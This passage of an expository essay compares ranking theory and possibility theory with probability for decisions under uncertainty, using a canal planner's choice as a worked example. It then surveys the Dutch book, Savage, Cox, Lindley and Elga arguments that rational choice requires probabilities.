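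Neither interpretation gives the planner everything she needs. If ranks are coarse probabilities, their meaning is fairly clear, but the minimum rule can be badly wrong. If they measure only belief, the rule may be exact, but she can't tell from the ranks alone how much weight to give a possible loss of 200 with rank 4.

### Statistical data

Spohn admits that ranking theory has no good way to deal with statistics, because relative frequencies are so closely tied to probabilities. The problem is serious even in a simple case. Suppose someone has no initial opinion about whether a coin is fair or biased towards heads. If it is fair, neither heads nor tails is ever surprising, so every sequence of tosses has rank 0. If it is biased, she gives each tail rank 1.

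She then tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads and 100 tails. This sequence has rank 0 given that the coin is fair, and rank 100 given that the coin is biased, because the ranks of the tails add up. She should therefore believe with firmness 100 that the coin is fair, whereas anyone using probabilities would conclude that it is heavily biased.

Spohn later became more hopeful that ranks could do something similar for laws with exceptions. On this approach, the rank of a possible world is the number of exceptions to the law in it. This may suit a rule such as "the herring return every spring", which people usually keep after one bad year. But the rank doesn't depend on the number of trials, so three failures in five years have the same rank as three in five hundred. Where the planner has good records, as she might of how often species survive in new waters, she would do better to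 use probabilities.

### What the numbers mean

The distances between ranks can affect what a person believes after learning something new. Suppose a second planner gives the four outcomes ranks 3, 0, 4 and 5, the same order as the first planner's. The two planners also agree about how surprising the survey's finding would be given each outcome. After learning the finding, the second planner has ranks 2, 0, 1 and 2, so she still believes in a small gain, while the first planner now believes in a decline. We therefore need to know what makes it true that a planner has one of these initial sets of ranks rather than the other.

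Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, answer this with a method that needs only yes-or-no beliefs. In a contraction, someone gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, explains how to determine the distances between ranks from a series of contractions.

Suppose the first planner also considers two further outcomes, an algal bloom with rank 5 and an earthquake with rank 6. We don't know any of her ranks, but we can ask what she would still believe after giving something up:

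1. She gives up the belief that there will be neither a decline nor a collapse. She now leaves a decline open but still disbelieves a collapse, so she disbelieved the collapse more firmly. Their ranks are now 0 and 2.
2. She gives up the belief that there will be neither a bloom nor an earthquake. Their ranks fall to 0 and 1.
3. She gives up the belief that there will be neither a collapse nor an earthquake. She now leaves the earthquake open but still disbelieves a collapse.

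At the start, the planner disbelieved the earthquake more firmly than the collapse. The reversal shows that the gap between decline and collapse is wider than the gap between bloom and earthquake. With enough comparisons like this, we can work out all her ranks once we choose a unit. Ranks are therefore on a ratio scale, as lengths are. If she doubled all her ranks, including those for the survey, they would still describe the same beliefs.

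This is a large improvement on Shackle's appeal to just noticeable differences in a feeling. However, the proof assumes that the person's answers are consistent and that the set of propositions is very rich, so that every proposition has several others of equal rank and any gap between ranks can be matched by another. A real planner's answers about a short list of outcomes might not be enough to determine her ranks.

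Since the unit is arbitrary, we also can't tell whether a biologist's rank of 2 means the same as the planner's. The planner needs other people's judgements, but she can't simply add a biologist's ranks to her own. Economists have a similar problem when they compare different people's utilities.

Kern-Isberner and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested directly whether people's degrees of disbelief follow the rules for ranks. They mention an experiment in which people made fewer mistakes about base rates when they worked with logarithms of probabilities. This is some evidence that people find adding easier than multiplying, but not that they use the minimum rule.

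### RankPL

Ranks are easier to compute with than probabilities, and researchers in artificial intelligence have used them since about 1990 to model reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Rienstra's RankPL is a programming language based on ranks. It has one statement for choosing between a normal course of events and a surprising one, whose rank the programmer sets, and another for recording an observation and updating the ranks. RankPL can also express both Spohn's and Shenoy's rules for uncertain evidence. Rienstra uses Shenoy's rule for a robot that must work out its location from a map and unreliable distance sensors.

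Another of Rienstra's examples is a circuit of five logic gates that counts how many of its three inputs are on. The program treats the failure of any gate as surprising to degree 1. In a test, one input is on, but the circuit outputs two. The program finds one explanation with rank 0, the failure of a particular gate. All the other explanations require at least two failures, so they have higher ranks. The programmer only has to describe how the circuit works, not write a separate method for finding faults. The program checks the least surprising possibilities first, so it can often stop early.

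This is a sensible way to find a fault in a small circuit that is known to be broken, but it is less reliable for deciding whether a large circuit is working. If the failure of each gate has rank 1, the program believes before any test that all the gates work, even if there are a thousand of them.

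## Choosing with possibilities and ranks

Possibilities and ranks describe what the canal planner believes, but she still has to decide whether to dig. In 1995, Dubois and Prade proposed a way of choosing with possibilities, which they and their colleagues developed into two rules, one cautious and one bold. There is little work on choosing with ranks besides a theory that Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy presented in 2000.

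### The cautious and bold rules

Both rules need a utility from 0 to 1 for each outcome, where 1 is the best outcome under discussion and 0 is the worst. Suppose the planner gives the large gain 1, the small gain 0.6, the decline 0.3 and the collapse 0. Waiting has a utility of 0.5 whatever happens. If π(s) is the possibility of outcome s and u(s) its utility, the two scores of an option are

cautious score = minimum over all outcomes s of max(1 − π(s), u(s))

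bold score = maximum over all outcomes s of min(π(s), u(s))

Since 1 − π(s) is Shackle's potential surprise, a bad outcome lowers the cautious score only as far as its surprise allows. Similarly, a good outcome raises the bold score only as far as its possibility allows. For digging, this gives:

| Outcome of digging | Possibility | Utility | Larger of 1 − π and u | Smaller of π and u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
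| s1: large trade gain | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| s2: small gain | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| s3: fisheries decline | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| s4: fisheries collapse | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Digging scores 0.4 under the cautious rule, because of the decline, and 0.7 under the bold rule, because of the large gain. Waiting scores 0.5 under both, so a cautious planner waits and a bold one digs.

If the planner knows nothing and gives every outcome possibility 1, the cautious score is the worst utility. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) therefore describes the cautious rule as a weighted version of Wald's rule. Like Shackle's rule, the cautious rule lets the planner discount a remote disaster.

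### The axioms and the common scale

Unlike Wald's and Hurwicz's criteria when they first appeared, these rules rest on axioms. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, set out four for the cautious rule. They concern prospects, which are lists of outcomes with their possibilities:

1. The person can rank all prospects consistently.
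2. If no outcome is less possible in one prospect than in another, the first prospect is not better than the second.
3. She can replace part of a prospect with something equally good without changing its value.
4. Every prospect is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst outcome in which the best is fully possible.

The axioms for the bold rule reverse the preference in the second axiom and, in the fourth, make the worst outcome fully possible instead of the best.

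*Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* also gives a derivation in Savage's style. It starts from a person's preferences among acts and gives conditions under which she chooses as if she had a possibility measure and followed one of the two rules. In principle, we could test from her choices whether she has such a measure. But some of the conditions come close to stating the rule itself. According to *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013), one axiom for the bold rule says that the decision-maker focuses on the best plausible states. Someone who doubts that she should choose this way will also doubt the axiom.

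Both rules compare possibility with utility, so they assume that the two share a scale, which is their strongest assumption. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, points out that the axiom about gambles provides this scale. Under the cautious rule, giving a decline the utility 0.3 means it is as good as a gamble in which a large gain has possibility 1 and a collapse has possibility 0.7. Waiting has a utility of 0.5, so it is as good as the same gamble with the possibility of collapse changed to 0.5.

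The order of the outcomes is not enough to apply the cautious rule. Suppose the planner lowers the utility of waiting to 0.35 and that of a decline to 0.2. The order of the outcomes and waiting doesn't change, and digging still has a cautious score of 0.4. But waiting now scores only 0.35, so she should dig under the cautious rule. She therefore has to judge whether waiting deserves a higher or lower grade than her belief, to degree 0.4, that there will be no harm. This is a strange comparison to make directly, and comparing waiting with gambles on a collapse isn't much easier.

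*Qualitative decision theory* investigates whether people can rank acts without a common scale. A simple method compares the possibility that digging turns out better than waiting with the possibility that it turns out worse. For the canal, these possibilities are 1 and 0.6, so the planner digs.

With probabilities, this method can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three equally probable outcomes and, from best to worst, the options are A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. With possibilities there is no such cycle, because each comparison is a tie at 1. But the method ignores how much better or worse an outcome is, so a collapse counts no more than a decline with the same possibility.

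### Ignored improvements and unlisted disasters

Suppose the engineers improve the canal so that the utility of a small gain rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The cautious score of digging stays at 0.4, because the decline alone determines it, while the bold score rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Some other improvements would not change the bold score. If the utility of a decline rose from 0.3 to 0.65 instead, for example, the bold score would stay at 0.7.

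Shackle's rule has the same fault. Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, call such rules inefficient because they violate strict Pareto dominance, the principle that an option better in some respect and worse in none should rank higher.

Despite its name, the cautious rule can also favor a risky option. Suppose a decline in the fisheries would be mild, with a utility of 0.6. Digging would then score 0.6, and the planner would dig despite the chance of a collapse. A collapse with possibility 0.2 can't bring the score below 0.8, and it would change her decision only if its possibility were above 0.5.

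A defender of the rule could reply that she has already agreed to this. She gave waiting a utility of 0.5 because it seemed as good as a gamble in which collapse has possibility 0.5. If she finds the advice reckless, she should raise the utility of waiting. The reply is fair, but it makes the whole decision depend on her answer to an odd question about a gamble.

The residual hypothesis causes the opposite problem. Suppose the planner admits that something not on her list might happen whether she digs or waits, assigns it possibility 1, and assumes the worst by giving it utility 0. It contributes max(0, 0) = 0 to the cautious score, so both options score 0 and the rule can't distinguish them. If she thinks only digging could lead to it, digging scores 0 and waiting 0.5, and the same reasoning would rule out anything new.

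If she gives the residual a lower possibility c, digging scores the smaller of 0.4 and 1 − c, and waiting scores the smaller of 0.5 and 1 − c. The options still tie if c is 0.6 or more. The bold rule avoids this problem only because it leaves out the residual.

Expected utility works better in this case. If an unlisted disaster has the same probability p and the same utility under both options, it adds the same amount to each option's expected utility and multiplies the rest by 1 − p. The order of the options therefore doesn't change unless p is 1.

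### Larger stakes

To see how much the rules lose by grading outcomes only in order, we can compare them with an expected payoff. We again convert the planner's ranks of 1, 0, 2 and 4 into powers of 0.1, so the probabilities are in the proportions 0.1, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, which add up to 1.1101. With the original payoffs, the expected payoff of digging is

(0.1 × 100 + 1 × 20 − 0.01 × 40 − 0.0001 × 200) / 1.1101 = 29.58 / 1.1101 ≈ 27

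At this probability, a loss of 200 from a collapse barely lowers the expected payoff, but a loss above about 296,000 makes it negative.

The cautious and bold scores don't change, because a collapse already has the worst grade. The bold planner would dig even if a collapse threatened the whole country. Under Shackle's rule, the size of the loss does matter, because a larger loss has greater ascendancy.

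The exact threshold depends on our choice of 0.1. With 0.5 it would be a loss of 960, and with 0.01 a loss of about 2.1 billion. The planner therefore can't determine from ranks alone how large a loss would be too large. But ranks don't justify treating every loss alike, and each of these probability assignments implies that some loss would be too large.

The planner could regrade the other outcomes in response. If a collapse became a thousand times worse, she would no longer think waiting only as good as a gamble in which collapse has possibility 0.5, and she might raise the utility of waiting to 0.9. In the case where a decline would be mild, she would then wait under the cautious rule, because digging can't score above 0.8.

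So the cautious rule can take larger stakes into account if she recalibrates carefully, but she has to notice for herself that she needs to. Recalibrating doesn't help under the bold rule as long as she considers a small gain better than waiting, because the small gain has possibility 1 and gives digging the higher score.

### Breaking ties

The cautious rule compares only the lowest entries in the table, so it ignores improvements to the others. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next lowest entries when the lowest are equal. For the original canal, the entries in order are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the utility of the small gain rises to 0.9, they become 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The lowest entries tie, so the improved canal ranks higher because its next entry is 0.8 rather than 0.6. Leximax, the counterpart for the bold rule, starts from the highest entries.

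Even then, some improvements don't affect the comparison. Raising the utility of a decline from 0.1 to 0.3 leaves its entry at 0.4, the larger of the two numbers behind it. So the refined rule keeps both numbers for each outcome and uses the smaller one to break any remaining tie. It can also compare options that share an unlisted disaster. The disaster adds a 0 to each list, the two zeros cancel out, and waiting is preferred because 0.5 is greater than 0.4.

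*Qualitative decision under uncertainty* shows that repairing the rules in this way leads back to special kinds of expected utility. We can see how this works for the canal. Call 1 − u the badness of an outcome. The cautious rule picks the option for which the largest value of min(π, badness) is smallest. Now replace the grades with numbers that fall very steeply:

| Grade | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
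|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻³¹ | 0 |

For each outcome, we multiply the number for its possibility by the number for its badness. A decline has possibility 0.6 and badness 0.7, so it contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴. A small gain contributes 10⁻¹⁵ and a collapse 10⁻³¹, so the total for digging is about 10⁻⁴. The total for waiting is about 10⁻⁷, so waiting is better. The numbers fall so fast that several lower products can never add up to a higher one, so adding the products gives the same decision as comparing the largest ones, except that the lower products can break ties.

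If we divide the numbers for the possibilities by their total, they become probabilities, and the calculation gives an ordinary expected utility. The probabilities are about 91 percent for a small gain, 9 percent for a large gain, 0.09 percent for a decline and 1 in 10³¹ for a collapse. Other sets of numbers that fall steeply would give the same decisions.

Fargier and Sabbadin stress that these expected utilities remain qualitative, because a person can apply them using only minimum, maximum and a reversal of the scale, without writing down any probabilities. Still, the result weakens the case for possibilistic rules as an alternative to expected utility. Someone who refused to put a probability on a collapse because nobody knows what it is will end up choosing as if that probability were almost zero. The refined rule also still ignores increases in the size of the worst loss.

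Refining a decision made in several steps is harder, because the planner has to compare whole plans. In *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues report that the earlier refinements didn't solve this problem. They extend the tie-breaking to decision trees and again find that an expected utility underlies it.

### Guo's one-shot decision theory

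Refined rules take more outcomes into account, whereas Peijun Guo's one-shot decision theory of 2011 judges each option by a single outcome. Guo designed it for decisions that a person makes only once. Like Shackle, he thought that such a person concentrates on particular outcomes instead of averaging. For each option, she focuses on one state of the world, considering both how possible it is and how satisfying its result would be. She then compares the options by their results in those states.

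Guo distinguished several ways of choosing the focus, depending on the person's attitude. One is to pick the state with the highest min(π, u), to find a state that is both quite possible and quite satisfying. For digging, that is the large gain. Another is to pick the state with the lowest max(1 − π, u), to find one that is quite possible but unsatisfying, which for digging is the decline.

This method differs from the bold and cautious rules in its second step. If the planner focuses on the large gain, she compares its full utility of 1 with the 0.5 for waiting, instead of reducing it to 0.7. If she focuses on the decline, she compares 0.3 with 0.5. In this example she makes the same decisions as before, digging in the first case and waiting in the second.

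Guo's theory may describe how some people think about a single large decision. As advice, it has the same weakness as Shackle's rule. Both ignore outcomes outside the focus, so the collapse affects neither decision here.

### Two numbers for each utility

Giang and Shenoy object to separate rules for pessimists and optimists. Suppose a prospect could lead to either a large gain or a collapse, both with possibility 1. Both rules score this prospect in ways that are hard to accept. The cautious rule gives it 0, the same as a certain collapse, while the bold rule gives it 1, the same as a certain large gain.

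Giang and Shenoy trace the problem to the cautious rule's axiom that knowing less is never better, and to the bold rule's axiom that it is never worse. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (Giang and Shenoy, 2013) gives an example with money. One prospect is a certain loss of $1,000. Another could bring either that loss or a gain of $1,000,000, both fully possible. By the cautious axiom, the certain loss is at least as good, even though the planner might gain a million dollars from the other prospect and can't lose more than $1,000 either way.

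Their alternative gives each outcome a pair of numbers, (λ, μ), at least one of which is 1. The pair describes a gamble that the planner finds equally good, in which the best outcome has possibility λ and the worst has possibility μ. The scale runs from (1, 0), the best outcome for certain, through (1, 1) to (0, 1), the worst outcome for certain. An option's score is also a pair:

(maximum over s of min(π(s), λ(s)), maximum over s of min(π(s), μ(s)))

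Suppose the planner assigns (1, 0.4) to a small gain, (0.3, 1) to a decline and (1, 1) to waiting. The large gain has (1, 0) and the collapse has (0, 1). For digging, the first number is the largest of 0.7, 1, 0.3 and 0, and the second is the largest of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so digging scores (1, 0.6). That is better than (1, 1) because the worst outcome is less possible, so she digs. If she had assigned (1, 0.5) to waiting, she would have waited.

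Giang and Shenoy prove that the cautious and bold rules are both special cases. The cautious rule applies if every outcome, even the worst, is as good as some gamble in which the best outcome is fully possible. The bold rule applies if every outcome is as good as some gamble in which the worst is fully possible. They argue that a person's attitude to risk should show up in how she values particular outcomes, as in standard utility theory, not in which theory she uses. This is an improvement because the planner doesn't have to decide whether she is an optimist or a pessimist before choosing.

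The scores are still very coarse. Weng considers a case with five outcomes and a scale of eleven grades, where his formula gives 61,051 possible prospects but the pairs can take only 21 values. In one of his examples, a person can have either the second-best outcome for certain or a prospect in which the best and second-best outcomes are both fully possible. Both options get the same pair, although she can't do worse with the second and might do better.

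Weng also finds that the usual way of combining stages loses information. Suppose a crisis has possibility 0.1, and in a crisis a good ending has possibility 1 and a disaster 0.5. The combined possibility of disaster is min(0.1, 0.5) = 0.1, the same as if disaster were the only possible ending. Weng's refined utility keeps lists of grades, so it can distinguish these cases and also ranks the better prospect higher in the example with five outcomes.

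Finer comparisons again depend on the chooser's attitude to uncertainty. Between a middling outcome for certain and a prospect in which a good and a bad outcome are both fully possible, Weng's pessimistic ordering ranks the certain outcome higher, his optimistic ordering ranks the prospect higher, and his neutral ordering leaves the two incomparable.

### Choosing with ranks

Giang and Shenoy originally developed their pairs for ranks. Each pair gives the ranks of the best and the worst outcome in the equivalent gamble, so at least one of the numbers is 0. The pair (0, 3) means that an outcome is as good as a gamble in which the planner believes with firmness 3 that she will get the best outcome, while (3, 0) means that she believes just as firmly that she will get the worst. To evaluate an option, she adds each outcome's rank to both numbers in that outcome's pair, then takes the minimum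 of the first numbers and the minimum of the second numbers.

| Outcome of digging | Rank | Utility pair | Pair plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: large trade gain | 1 | (0, ∞) | (1, ∞) |
| s2: small gain | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| s3: fisheries decline | 2 | (1, 0) | (3, 2) |
| s4: fisheries collapse | 4 | (∞, 0) | (∞, 4) |

Digging has the value (0, 2). The planner digs if waiting is neutral, at (0, 0), but waits if waiting has the value (0, 3). The formula is the ranking counterpart of expected utility and, like ranks in general, it handles many small risks poorly.

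The best outcome has infinite utility in this theory. Spohn admits that this seems embarrassing, but explains that other outcomes can still outweigh it. The infinite utility only means that no gamble is as good as the best outcome unless the worst is ruled out. A more awkward problem is that the utilities depend on the arbitrary unit of the ranks. If the planner doubled all her ranks, she would have to double her utilities too.

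Giang and Shenoy give the example of a woman who wants to build a house in an earthquake zone. Earthquake intensity runs from 0, meaning no earthquake, to 12. She believes that an earthquake of intensity 4 will happen while she owns the house, so she gives it rank 0. She gives intensities 3 and 5 rank 1, and intensity 12 rank 7. Her utility for intensity 3 is (0, 0), which is neutral, and her utility for intensity 4 is (2, 0), which is somewhat bad. The whole situation has utility (1, 0), between the two. They conclude that she should build a house that can survive an earthquake of intensity 4.

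That advice may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the calculation, which evaluates one situation rather than comparing houses and leaves out the cost of a stronger house. The example still shows the advantage over Wald's rule, which would make her prepare for intensity 12 however firmly she disbelieved in it.

They also show that their formula agrees with expected utility if both ranks and utilities stand for orders of magnitude. If the planner wrote the payoffs as powers of ten, she could take the stakes into account. A small gain of 20, with rank 0, is of order 10¹. A collapse with rank 4 and a loss of about 10² contributes a loss of order 10⁻², so she digs. If the collapse meant a loss of 10⁶, it would contribute a loss of order 10², and she would wait. At 10⁵, the gain and the contributed loss are of the same order, and she can't tell which is larger. This is crude, but for a rare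 disaster it is more useful than a scale with a fixed worst grade. Fargier and Sabbadin also count order-of-magnitude rules among the inefficient ones. For example, a gain of 65 would count the same as one of 20.

Spohn illustrates the theory with an academic who has a reasonably satisfying permanent job. She is offered a more exciting one, which will become permanent after five years if she does well; otherwise, she will have to look for work. If her present job is the neutral point between these two results, she should accept if she believes she will succeed and decline if she believes she won't.

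Then her present employer offers her a chance of promotion. Suppose the promotion would be worth (0, x), and she believes with firmness p that she would get it. Under the rule, she should accept the new job only if she believes in her success there more firmly than the smaller of x and p. If she believes in that success with firmness 2, she should move if the promotion is worth only (0, 1), however firmly she believes she would get it, but she should stay if x and p are both 3.

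Spohn finds this plausible but grants that the advice may look quite implausible in other cases. He adds that it may be hard to say whether it looks that way only because standard decision theory has shaped our intuitions. This defence would be stronger if we had independent reasons to trust the rule. In the canal example, ignoring the size of the worst loss seems wrong even to someone who has never calculated an expected utility.

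He also complains more broadly that nobody has developed these theories very far. There are now many sets of axioms for different measures of uncertainty, but he finds little discussion of which a rational person should accept. Standard decision theory extends to statistics, planning and games, but it is unclear how to do game theory with ranks or possibilities, or even what would correspond to an equilibrium in which players choose their moves at random.

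Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, still calls the decision theory for ranks "wanting" and says Giang and Shenoy's is the only proposal so far. Giang and Shenoy, however, cite earlier work by Judea Pearl and his associates, who derived decision rules by treating ranks as orders of magnitude of probability but gave no axioms for preferences. Spohn modifies Giang and Shenoy's theory and connects it with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. He hopes it will also be useful to legal theory.

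## Arguments that rational choice requires probabilities

Supporters of probability usually argue that anyone whose grades of uncertainty break the probability axioms is making a mistake, whichever rule she uses to choose, rather than criticising the rules for possibilities and ranks one at a time. Lindley (1990) spoke of "the inevitability of probability" and said that strict proofs leave no room for "whim or fancy" in how we combine uncertainties. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid proof has to reject a premise, and some premises of these proofs are much easier to give up than others.

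### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument based on it, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, runs roughly as follows:

1. For every proposition, a rational person has one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true.
2. If she finds each of several bets acceptable, she will accept them all together.
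3. She will not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.
4. Her prices must then obey the probability axioms, because any other prices would allow a Dutch book.

Suppose the canal is going ahead and people are trading tickets on whether it will cause harm, each paying 1 if its outcome occurs. The planner gives "no harm" necessity 0.4 and possibility 1, and "some harm" necessity 0 and possibility 0.6. If she used the necessities as her prices, she would sell both tickets for a total of 0.4 and pay out 1, losing 0.6 whatever happened. If she used the possibilities, she would buy both tickets for 1.6 and get back 1, again losing 0.6 whatever happened.

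A defender of possibility theory can deny that she has only one price for each ticket. If possibility is an upper probability and necessity a lower one, she would naturally buy a ticket for at most its necessity and sell it for at least its possibility. She then pays at most 0.4 for the "no harm" ticket and sells it for no less than 1. Buying both tickets costs her at most 0.4 and returns 1. If she sells both, she receives at least 1.6 and pays out 1.

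No larger set of bets can be a Dutch book against her either, because a Dutch book would make her lose money in every outcome, and she can't lose money if the gain is small. That outcome has possibility 1, so every proposition that is false in it has necessity 0, and she paid nothing for any losing ticket she bought. Every proposition that is true in it has possibility 1, so she received at least 1 for any winning ticket she sold.

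Her caution does make her miss some good bets. At any price between 0.4 and 1, she will neither buy nor sell a ticket on "no harm". The probability of no harm was 0.70 in the first version of the canal table and 0.65 in the second, so someone who accepted either version would buy the ticket at 0.45. The planner can even miss a certain profit. If one dealer sells "no harm" at 0.45 and another sells "some harm" at 0.45, she refuses each ticket when she considers it alone, although the two together cost 0.90 and pay 1.

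Ranks don't give prices, so a defender of ranks can more simply reject the premise that each bet has a single price. But the defender still has to explain how someone whose beliefs are represented by ranks should bet, and the theory of choice with ranks is not well developed.

Shackle's point that some decisions happen only once does not answer this argument, because the sure loss above came from two tickets on a single canal and needed no long run of trials. The planner might refuse to trade tickets, but she must still choose between digging and waiting, and digging is itself a gamble. Setting separate prices for buying and selling protects her from a sure loss equally well whether she bets once or every day.

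### Savage's axioms

Savage's theorem starts from preferences among options rather than from prices. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, explains its main postulates. Two of them matter most here:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Her preferences must also be transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
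- **The sure-thing principle:** if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which option she prefers.

A planner who uses lower and upper probabilities without any further rule violates completeness. The expected utility of digging ranges from −5 to +10, so she neither prefers one of digging and waiting to the other nor considers them equally good. The cautious and bold rules for possibilities satisfy completeness because they score every option, but they violate the sure-thing principle.

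We can see this by comparing the original canal with an improved one on which a small gain has utility 0.9 instead of 0.6. A decline in the fisheries would be equally bad for both canals, so its utility should not affect the comparison. Under the cautious rule, it does:

| Utility of a decline | Score of the original canal | Score of the improved canal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

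The planner prefers the improved canal if a decline would be almost harmless, but she is indifferent if it would be serious. The bold rule has the same fault, except that under that rule a good shared outcome hides the difference.

The cautious rule also breaks another of Savage's postulates, that the size of a prize should not affect which event a person would rather bet on. If the prize has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a bet on "no collapse" scores 0.8 and a bet on "no harm" scores 0.4. If the prize has utility only 0.3, both score 0.3.

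The usual reasoning behind the sure-thing principle doesn't quite rule out the tie between the two canals. As Ellsberg presents it, if a person would not prefer an option after learning that an event will happen, or after learning that it won't, she should not prefer it now. The planner obeys this, because she never prefers the original canal. Savage's postulate goes further and requires her to still prefer the improved canal when a decline becomes serious.

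The tie is still hard to defend, because the improved canal is better than the unimproved one in one outcome and worse in none. Ellsberg calls a postulate against choosing dominated options "noncontroversial". Breaking the tie in favor of the improved canal would satisfy this postulate, but it leads back to a special kind of expected utility.

It is also unclear who should decide whether an axiom is binding. Zappia (2018), in *Rationality under uncertainty*, discusses Gilboa's test, under which a choice is irrational for someone if she would want to change it after seeing it analysed. Savage expected reasonable people to correct their choices when they saw that they had violated his axioms. Many people keep Ellsberg's choices even then, so by Gilboa's test those choices are not irrational for them.

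The test gives less support to the cautious rule, because a planner who found she would turn down a free improvement would probably be embarrassed.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox used neither bets nor preferences. In 1946 he considered how any sensible grade of plausibility would have to behave, and made these main assumptions:

1. A single real number represents how plausible a proposition is, given the available information.
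2. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
4. If there are several correct ways to work out a plausibility, they all give the same answer.

Consistency requires that "A and B and C" gets the same grade whether we combine A with B first or B with C first. If raising the grade of either part always raises the grade of the whole, the rule for "and" must be multiplication on some scale. The assumption about "not A" then implies that the grades of A and "not A", perhaps after raising both to the same power, add up to 1. The grades are therefore probabilities written on another scale. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern later found a counterexample to Cox's original version, so the proof needs further assumptions.

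Possibility theory rejects the assumption that the grade of "not A" can be calculated from the grade of A. In the canal example, "small gain" and "no harm" both have possibility 1, but their negations have possibilities of 0.7 and 0.6. No formula can give both values from the same number, so the planner needs two grades for each statement.

But this doesn't fully answer Cox, because we can combine the two grades into one number by subtracting the rank of A from the rank of "not A". With the planner's original ranks, this gives 2 for "no harm" and −2 for "some harm", so changing the sign gives the grade of the opposite. The rule for "and" also works with these numbers, as Cox requires.

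A defender of ranks must therefore deny that the grade of "A and B" always rises when the grade of one part does. Suppose the planner believes with firmness 2 that there will be no harm and, given no harm, believes with firmness 5 that the ports will stay solvent. She then believes the two together with firmness 2, and would still do so if the 5 rose to 6.

This is harder to defend than having two grades. If the planner becomes surer of one part and no less sure of the other, it seems she should be surer of the whole. A follower of Spohn can reply that a conclusion is only as firm as its weakest support, which may be reasonable for plain beliefs. But the same idea causes the trouble with the twenty small risks to the fisheries, so Cox's theorem exposes a real weakness of ranks.

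### Lindley's penalties

Lindley published another argument in 1982. Suppose a person has to describe her uncertainty about each proposition by one number and then pays a penalty, which is larger the further the number is from the truth. The truth counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. De Finetti had used the square of the distance as the penalty. For the canal, this gives:

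| Numbers for "no harm" and "some harm" | Total penalty if there is no harm | Total penalty if there is harm |
|---|---|---|
| Necessities: 0.4 and 0 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Possibilities: 1 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Probabilities: 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Whether or not there is harm, the planner's penalty would have been lower if she had stated 0.7 and 0.3. When penalties are squared distances, some set of probabilities gets a lower penalty in every case than any given numbers that break the axioms, but nothing beats numbers that obey the axioms in this way. Lindley showed that, for a broad class of penalties, a person's numbers can avoid being beaten in every case only if a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari 2023) extends this argument to several non-classical logics.

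No useful formula turns the planner's possibilities into probabilities. Since "small gain" and "no harm" have the same possibility, any such formula would have to give them the same probability, so the large gain would have probability zero.

She can deny the premise that she must describe her uncertainty by one number. She would give two numbers for "no harm", 0.4 and 1, and she means neither as her best estimate of the truth. A rank isn't an estimate of the truth either. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, de Finetti's argument from bets and his argument from squared distances lead to the same notion of coherence. So someone who has already denied that she has a single price has little new reason to accept that she must state a single number.

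The choice of penalty also needs a defence. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, notes that arguments of this kind usually assume "propriety", which means a person with a probability never expects another number to do better than her own. A penalty equal to the distance from the truth lacks this property. Someone with a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she states 0.7, but only 0.3 if she states 1. A critic can ask why the penalty must suit people who already have probabilities, when the argument is supposed to show that everyone should have them.

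Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, also issued a more practical challenge, claiming that probability can do anything another method can do, and do it better. He supported this with examples involving fuzzy logic and belief functions. This is a fairer test than a proof whose premises exclude the other methods from the start. Probability clearly does better on coin tosses and on many small risks. Its advantage is less clear where there is no genuine prior information, because possibilistic methods can then limit how often a false hypothesis looks well supported.

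### Elga's two bets

The planner refused two tickets that together guaranteed a profit because she had separate prices for buying and selling. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses this kind of case to argue that rational people always have exact probabilities.

Elga argues that there is no good rule for acting on a range of probabilities, although his opening example seems to support using one. In the example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 10 to 80 percent seems more reasonable.

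Let H be any proposition. A bookmaker offers two bets, one immediately after the other:

- **Bet A:** lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

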